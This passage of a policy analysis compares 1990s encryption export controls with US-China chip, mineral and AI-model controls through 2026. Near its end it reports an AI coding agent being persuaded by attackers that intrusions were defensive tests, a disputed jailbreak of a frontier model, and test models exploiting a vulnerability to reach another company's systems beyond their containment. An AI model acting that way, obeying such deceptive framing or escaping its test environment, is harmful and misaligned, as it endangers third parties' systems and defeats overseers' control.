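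Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method and wanted to publish it with its source code, but the State Department told him that he needed a licence. He challenged the rules in court in 1995, in a case that EFF sponsored. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. It objected to officials' power to stop a publication without clear standards or a firm deadline. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore put pressure on the government but left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

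Foreign companies were also selling encryption. By March 1996 the American security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 American and foreign products. Critics of the controls often cited its survey, but the count did not measure quality. When the National Research Council's committee read the brochures for some foreign products, it found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character. American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer with ordinary programming skills opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

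American officials had a better argument based on convenience. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, so someone who wanted a spreadsheet or a web browser still bought an American one with whatever encryption it included.

That advantage did not last. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free library for encrypting web traffic. It became the basis of OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers later used. In October 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

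American companies also had legal ways around the controls. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption. RSA Data Security, whose encryption methods many American programs used, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software. The National Research Council noted that the scientists' software might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export.

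### Weaker products at home, and a delay abroad

The controls left Americans with weaker encryption too, although no law limited what they could use. Companies often sold the exportable version of a program everywhere, because a second version is cheap to make but costs much more to market and support. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in shops and a 40-bit version online, which most Americans downloaded because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though many probably didn't. Another company removed all encryption from a product, including functions for checking users' identities that the rules would probably have allowed.

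In some cases, the controls on encryption directly harmed the security they were meant to protect. The National Research Council's committee heard about a break-in at a multinational company's office in China, in which the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

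The committee could not determine the size of the market that the controls affected to within a factor of 100. Annual sales of specialised security products were several hundred million dollars, while those of products that might include encryption were tens of billions. Lost sales were also hard to count, because customers who avoided American suppliers seldom explained why, and some never asked them for a bid. Industry groups claimed billions in losses, but their figures usually counted the whole price of a product when only one feature was missing.

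Defenders of the controls could still argue that they worked for some years, and the committee partly agreed. It found that the controls had noticeably slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign rivals offered convenient alternatives. An intelligence agency benefits when most people send unencrypted messages, even if anyone who cares can download PGP. To preserve this benefit, Washington only had to influence the default settings in a few large American companies' products.

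Export controls slowed the spread of encryption, mainly among ordinary users and companies. They could not stop the major powers, which developed their own. Few people used encryption even inside the United States, where it was legal, and most web pages still loaded without it in 2015, long after the controls had eased. Indifference and inconvenience therefore probably account for much of the delay.

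The government loosened its controls in steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for products with "key recovery", which let authorities obtain a spare key. The National Research Council's panel had called for looser controls earlier that year, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. In 1998, the year EFF's machine broke DES, the government relaxed its rules on 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Industry pressure, foreign competition, the court case and the growth of online shopping all favored looser controls, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

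### The flaws that surfaced in 2015

The old limits kept causing trouble after the government dropped them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. To comply with American law, programmers in the 1990s included weak "export" methods in the standard for these connections. Many servers still accepted them in 2015, although almost nobody needed them.

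In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could change a browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, and because of a programming error several major browsers accepted it even though they had requested a stronger one. By then anyone could break a 512-bit key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Servers often reused the same weak key for many connections, so an attacker might need to break it only once. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

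Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related flaw, called Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. FREAK affected RSA, one way of exchanging keys, while Logjam affected another, called Diffie-Hellman (Bassill 2015). Unlike FREAK, Logjam did not require a browser error. The server signed the numbers it sent, but the signature did not cover the encryption method named in the request the server had received. A browser that had requested strong encryption could therefore treat the 512-bit numbers as an ordinary, badly chosen reply.

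The attacker still had to work out the secret before the connection timed out. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so Adrian and colleagues could do most of the calculation in advance. After a week of this, they could break each connection in about a minute. They could attack about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

Browser makers fixed both flaws after the researchers reported them. Programmers and server administrators share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the export methods. But without the controls, the standard's designers would have had much less reason to include deliberately weak encryption. Products designed to satisfy the controls stayed in use for decades, even though Washington could change the rules quickly.

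### Satellites without American parts

Unlike encryption software, a commercial satellite costs many millions of dollars and cannot be copied over the internet. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and a congressional committee later concluded that they had given China knowledge useful for its missiles. The administration had meanwhile moved the licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. Congress reversed this, and satellites and their parts returned to the munitions list in March 1999.

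The change mattered because the two lists worked differently. The National Research Council explained in its encryption study that the State Department could take as long as it wanted over a munitions licence and could ignore whether comparable products were available abroad. The munitions rules also applied to foreign satellites containing controlled American parts, so a French manufacturer that used even one needed US permission to send the finished satellite to China for launch.

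The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite without controlled American parts. It advertised the satellite as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. Chinese operators bought such satellites and launched them on Chinese rockets. But controlled parts proved difficult to eliminate, and Thales Alenia dropped the label in 2013 after it emerged that American suppliers had misclassified some components.

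By one count, the US share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. American manufacturers blamed the munitions rules, but their 1998 share was unusually high because they were building dozens of satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two telephone networks that later went bankrupt. The telecommunications crash after 2000 reduced orders generally. Operators bought only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change each country's share. European manufacturers had also merged and improved.

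Because of these other causes, we cannot attribute the whole fall of 22 percentage points to export controls. The advertising is better evidence that the controls did some harm, because a manufacturer would have little reason to boast about avoiding American parts unless customers cared. American component makers probably suffered more than the market-share figures suggest, since they could also lose sales on satellites that no American company had competed to build. Some of them also supplied the US military, which had an interest in keeping them in business.

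Congress returned control over satellite licensing to the president in January 2013. In 2014 the administration moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's list, but kept the ban on exporting them to China. Undoing most of the restriction, which Congress had imposed in a few months, took 15 years. European firms spent much of that time designing satellites without the restricted American parts.

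### How far model weights resemble encryption

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the encryption controls as a failed precedent for controlling open-weight models. The resemblance is strongest once the weights are public, because two warnings the National Research Council gave about software then apply to them. It warned that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and that the governments Washington most wanted to stop were the least likely to respect copyright.

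Leading AI models are much harder to produce than encryption software was. One capable programmer could write a strong encryption program from published research, so there were thousands of potential suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that training a single leading model may cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Very few organisations can pay this much, which makes it easier for a government to control the source. That advantage shrinks for older models, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

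Running a model is also harder than running encryption software. An ordinary personal computer could encrypt a message in 1995, but Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Just storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of several advanced AI chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a leaked model a country can run, whereas nothing comparable limited the use of leaked encryption software. But a company with only a few chips can still run a smaller model, and one without any can rent computing power abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could serve capable models from its own computers for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

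A developer can also keep weights secret and still sell the model's answers. Encryption is much less suited to secrecy, because both sides of a conversation need compatible software and because experts trust a method more after outsiders have tried to break it. RSA Data Security kept RC4, the method used in many 40-bit products, as a trade secret until someone posted it online in 1994. Weights are also harder to smuggle because of their size, although a thief needs to succeed only once. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, while a trillion weights need about a million times as much space. Printing them in books, at 5,000 characters a page, would take roughly 400 million pages.

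The legal arguments don't fully apply to AI either. Bernstein's lawyers could show that programmers read source code to learn from one another. Nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, so it is less obvious that publishing a model's weights counts as speech, although the research papers describing the model clearly do.

Stolen weights also lose much of their commercial value as newer models appear. A good 128-bit encryption program from the 1990s may still protect messages today, so delaying its export by a few years only postponed a permanent loss. Keeping a model's weights secret for the same few years might cover most of the time they are worth stealing. For commercial competition, a temporary control is therefore more useful on weights than it was on encryption. It helps less against a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software that organisations are slow to repair, because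 an old model still has that ability after better ones appear.

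## Chips and critical minerals from 2022 to 2026: how each side answered the other's controls

Chip controls can limit how many copies of an AI model a rival runs, but only while the rival can neither make enough chips itself nor force the exporter to back down. The Soviet Union cut its manganese shipments in 1949, possibly to make Washington back down, but American steelmakers soon found other suppliers. China has much more control over the supply of several metals that Western factories need. Since 2023 it has answered American chip rules, and later American tariffs, with export controls on those metals, usually within days.

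| Move by the United States or an ally | Chinese answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: AI chips and chip-making tools | No mineral controls | – |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch licensing of chip-making machines | 3 July: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| 17 October 2023: more chips, more countries | 20 October: licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: memory chips, more tools, 140 firms | 3 December: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day |
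| 2 April 2025: tariffs | 4 April: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: subsidiaries of listed firms | 9 October: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| 16 November 2026: rented computing power | 17 November: threat of countermeasures | 1 day, but no new control by late November |

### Three rounds of American chip rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the software and machines for making them, and the parts for building those machines. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that each later restriction in this list closed a way around the one before it. For example, a Chinese firm that could not buy the chips might otherwise have bought the tools to make them.

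The US controls covered civilian buyers as well as military ones. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* argues that controls aimed only at the military could not work, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes commercial AI available to the armed forces. CoCom's members had usually resisted such broad controls, but Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar rules for chip-making machines.

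The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed this connection on two of its best chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

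The October 2023 rule dropped the connection test and instead limited a chip's total processing power and its processing power relative to its size, which covered both chips. It also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to prevent resale. In comments published by CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, Paul Scharre said officials wanted to cut China off from leading chips without constraining American firms too much. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned that if a company designed another chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the A800 had been on sale for nearly a year before her department banned it, and Nvidia soon designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

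The December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly, and this memory is more than 130 times as fast as ordinary memory, according to CSIS. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still depended on Samsung for it. Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American firm Micron made nearly all of the world's supply in 2023, so South Korea's was the only other government whose cooperation Washington needed.

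The same rule extended American controls to chip-making machines built abroad with American technology. It exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Reagan did not offer the pipeline suppliers a similar exemption in 1982.

Officials also dealt with two factories at SMIC, China's largest chip maker. SMIC could legally buy American tools for the one that made older chips but not for the one that made advanced chips. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between them, so in practice they were one factory. The Bucy task force had warned about buyers' promises for this reason.

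### Licences for minerals, then a ban

China's first mineral controls were fairly mild. From August 2023 Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips, fibre-optic cable and military sensors. From December they also needed one for types of graphite used in batteries. The Chinese government said the rules did not target any particular country, so the evidence for retaliation is mostly the timing of the rules, as with Soviet manganese.

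The licences showed foreign buyers how much they depended on China, which produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). By comparison, the Soviet Union had supplied only about a third of American manganese imports.

China responded much more harshly to the December 2024 chip rule. The next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in a memo that week, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), that it expected Beijing to keep some room to react to Donald Trump, who was about to return as president.

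### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China began to require export licences for seven of them in April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries. That month the Commerce Department, citing security, blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The department reversed itself in July, and Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said Washington had agreed to the sales as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. Trump defended the decision by calling the chip "obsolete".

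At the end of September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed firms to any company they owned at least half of. Ten days later the Chinese government greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Under the new rules, foreign manufacturers would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. The United States had long used extraterritorial controls of this kind.

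Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States agreed to suspend the subsidiary rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. China suspended its October controls for a year and also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The American chip rules of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force, and so did China's licensing of the first seven rare earths. Apart from the gallium ban, the measures each side suspended were mostly only weeks old.

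### American chips that Beijing did not want

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, though weaker than Nvidia's newest. The Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case in January 2026. The chips were made in Taiwan and had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

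By mid-May Nvidia had not sold a single H200 in China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities would not let companies buy the chip, just as they had told companies to avoid the H20 after Washington lifted its ban. Because Washington had already cut off the H20 once, the authorities didn't want Chinese firms to depend on another chip they might lose, and they also wanted to keep customers for Chinese chip makers. Brookings compares this with how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while a local network caught up.

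Beijing later relaxed its restrictions slightly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland. An H200 does six to seven times as many calculations a second as an H20, so the chips in Hong Kong had the raw speed of about 4 million H20s. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and did not explain why.

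### The rule on rented computing

The chip rules originally covered shipments of hardware but not remote use, so Chinese companies could still rent chips located abroad. iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that the United States had blacklisted, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described rented computing as the easiest way around the controls.

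The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, is meant to close this gap by controlling the hardware. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports advanced chips or transfers them abroad needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units on the scale US rules use for processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Separate sites count together if their operator links them to work as one.

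Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One easy countermeasure was to let its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November, but the ministry extended the pause three days before that date.

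The extension brought the pause on mineral controls into line with the rest of the truce. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments had formally extended the truce on 9 November. At the start of December 2026, the truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the deadline for foreign data centres.

### What the controls did to Chinese computing power

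In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. The count missed most of the world's clusters, so the shares are rough.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) compares China's sources of chips. In 2024 Chinese companies legally imported about 1 million H20s, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. These counts understate Huawei's capacity, because one of its best processors did about as much raw calculation as five H20s. But Huawei also depended heavily on foreign factories. Until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for it from TSMC in Taiwan, enough for at most about a million of Huawei's best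 processors, which each combine two such chips.

Chip-making machines were probably the tighter constraint. SMIC was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC instead used older machines to print fine patterns in several simpler passes. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made this way, although CSIS notes that the 2022 controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres. Extra passes take more machine time and give each chip more chances to fail. As with East Germany's megabit chip, the phone was therefore better evidence that SMIC could make such chips than that it could make them cheaply or in large numbers.

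Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Straits Times reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips would provide 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and chips rented abroad nearly a third. If that forecast is right, perfect enforcement of the current rules would remove almost two-fifths of China's expected advanced computing power.

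Enforcement so far gives little reason to expect that. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, is under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials began looking into it in 2024, but in November 2026 they were still arguing about why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict its purchases, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

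The cost to Nvidia is easier to see. Brookings estimates that Nvidia's H20 sales in China were $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. When Washington blocked the chip in April 2025, the company announced a $5.5 billion charge. It earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales in one quarter of 2026 and expected no licensed sales in the next quarter. As with Finan's estimate for 1985, lost sales overstate the loss to the United States, because Nvidia could probably sell much of the same factories' output to other customers.

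### DeepSeek and the case for efficiency

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the most to convince people that good software could make up for scarce chips. It reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. This figure understates what the model cost to develop because it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

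V3 has 671 billion weights, but a routing step selects about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which saves most of the calculation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and compressed the model's record of the text so far to save memory. Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to satisfy the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to work around them.

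Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as evidence that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. But DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia sold through a loophole, so the model is little evidence of what the company could have done without them. Efficient methods help a company that is short of chips compete, but American developers can adopt the same methods and run them on many more chips, so having more chips is still an advantage.

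DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API, presumably because it could not meet demand.

### Shortage or substitution

Some analysts think the controls still hold back Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. Liang's complaint, the smuggling and the renting all fit this view, since companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble for chips they did not need. The shortage also limits what China can sell. AI Frontiers found only one deal to use Huawei's AI chips in a foreign data centre, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

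This view makes it hard to explain why Beijing left 600,000 powerful chips in Hong Kong, or why Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones, though some Chinese developers may have gained from training on American models' outputs. It also fits poorly with media reports, cited by AI Frontiers, that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025. But many of the country's medium-sized data centres seem to have been too unreliable to serve models at scale, so the best laboratories could have been short of chips while the country as a whole had a surplus.

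Brookings argues instead that the controls pushed China into replacing American chips. Its best evidence is that Beijing refused to return to Nvidia's chips when it had the chance. DeepSeek's V4 model, which the company optimised for Huawei's chips, also shows that Chinese developers are adapting their software. Huawei says a new design that stacks circuits will match TSMC's most advanced planned chips by 2031, though this is only the company's own forecast.

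However, if substitution had already succeeded, Chinese companies would have little reason to rent so much American hardware. Brookings calls the reported evasion "marginal", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that it will account for nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power. Later H200 sales also made its claim that American firms had no share of the Chinese market out of date. DeepSeek's work on V4 shows that Huawei's chips can run a leading model, but training one is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without a serious fault. And China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can only have sped up its development.

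The two readings differ mainly in their predictions. In both, Chinese companies are short of computing power now, and Brookings itself blames the shortage for keeping their models months behind. Beijing seems to have accepted that shortage to build a domestic industry. France made a similar choice with its Plan Calcul, but its weapons designers were still trying to buy an American computer nine years later. China has far more money, engineers and customers than France had, though it also needs machines that nobody outside the Netherlands can yet make. The rule on rented computing should provide better evidence. If officials enforce it and Chinese laboratories still keep pace by training on Huawei's chips, the substitution argument will look much stronger.

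### Retaliation when each side needs the other

Chinese officials responded by restricting metals, because the United States did not depend on Chinese AI chips. Their rare-earth controls won more concessions than years of diplomatic protest had, including the release of the H20 chip and the suspension of the subsidiary rule. The controls worked, unlike the Soviet cut in manganese exports, because China controls most of the refining and new refineries take years to build. But Washington gave up only recent or marginal controls and kept the ones it valued most, the main chip rules of 2022 to 2024.

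The threat of retaliation also seems to have weakened American enforcement. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This effect depends on who makes the decisions. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS, 2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient partly because American agencies had "different practices".

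The truce covered only some measures, and both governments kept retaliating with others. In June 2026 China put 10 American firms on its export control list and restricted 46 in government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). In August it tightened controls on drones and their components and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (China Daily, 2026) presents the August steps as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies. The June and August measures did some harm to the United States without putting the rare-earth deal at risk.

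Each side also loses leverage when it uses its controls. Washington's reversals on the H20 gave Beijing a reason to keep American chips out, and China's rare-earth controls led the Pentagon to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, in July 2025 and guarantee it a minimum price. A government therefore has good reason to keep a control as a threat rather than use it. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, described the suspended mineral controls as a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing could use if the next American chip rule went further.

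China's threat to withhold minerals may lose its force sooner than American chip controls do. Western firms already know how to refine rare earths and gallium. The main obstacles are time, pollution and cheap Chinese competition, and subsidies can partly overcome them. Making the best chips without ASML's machines is a harder technical problem. If China's threat does weaken first, the Chinese government has a reason to use its minerals to win lasting concessions within the next few years, while American officials have a reason to agree only to short truces.

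## US controls on model weights and on the use of running models

Chip controls do not stop Chinese firms from using American models through an API or running the models' weights on rented hardware. The US government first tried to control weights, in a rule it issued in January 2025 and dropped four months later. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two models that were already running.

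### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration issued the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in its last days in office. The rule covered chips as well as weights, and for chips it sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could buy almost none. Every other country got a quota of total processing power, which *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls an "unprecedented step". Poland and Israel were in this group, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies placed there strongly criticised the rule.

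For the first time, companies would also have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time, can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations as the threshold.

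Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another legal summary, describes a control that extended to some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. But companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send their weights almost anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo.

The rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. Officials were in effect applying a foreign availability test. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models. The control also did not apply to customers who used a model through an API.

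The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before the main obligations took effect. It said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Under either description, the rule did not establish whether licensing could keep weights out of China.

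### The companies' own limits

American developers had already chosen to exclude most Chinese customers. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but programmers there reached its API, often through servers in other countries. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would block this traffic from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered discounts and technical help to developers who switched. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said it would keep serving its business customers in China.

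Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not serve China either. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in China or another excluded country, wherever those companies operated. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services. Later that month the Commerce Department adopted a similar ownership test for subsidiaries of firms on export restriction lists.

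These limits work best on customers who give their real names. A ban on Chinese customers can keep a tool from an ordinary business, but an intelligence service is used to working through false accounts. Also in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about 30 companies and government bodies, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

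### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The US government began to treat the most capable models as possible weapons.

On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of such models within 60 days. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help choose those partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order specified that these provisions did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial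 Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would not cover developers that declined to take part.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its two newest and most powerful models. Fable 5, the widely used one, had safeguards meant to block misuse for hacking and had been on sale for three days. The requirement applied worldwide, and it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, unless they were permanent residents.

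Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. A billing address doesn't show a customer's citizenship, and an American company's account may serve employees from many countries. Within hours, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept running. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, which interrupted some businesses in the middle of a task.

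Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies, so nearly all the customers who lost access were in the United States or in countries Anthropic was willing to serve. The letter may have stopped some Chinese users with false accounts, but it mostly disrupted customers in friendly countries. Most of the sales lost to export controls in the 1980s were also sales to friendly countries.

### The dispute over the security reason

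Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards through prompting, and that this gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

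Anthropic disagreed with almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It understood the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock the model's hacking abilities in general. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, none of the leading developers could release anything.

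Neither side published the report behind the dispute. Anthropic's reply is again an argument about foreign availability, since foreigners could still use GPT-5.5. But that argument applies only to the abilities the tester demonstrated, and officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock others that GPT-5.5 lacked.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had been trying since earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release, and said it was hard to tell safety concerns from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But less than two weeks later,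 officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, which weakens the charge that they were singling out Anthropic.

Events in July gave more support to the government's general worry than to its remedy. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test it believed was isolated, had exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment inside the developer, which a licence controlling who may be a customer does nothing to fix.

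### Whether using a model is an export

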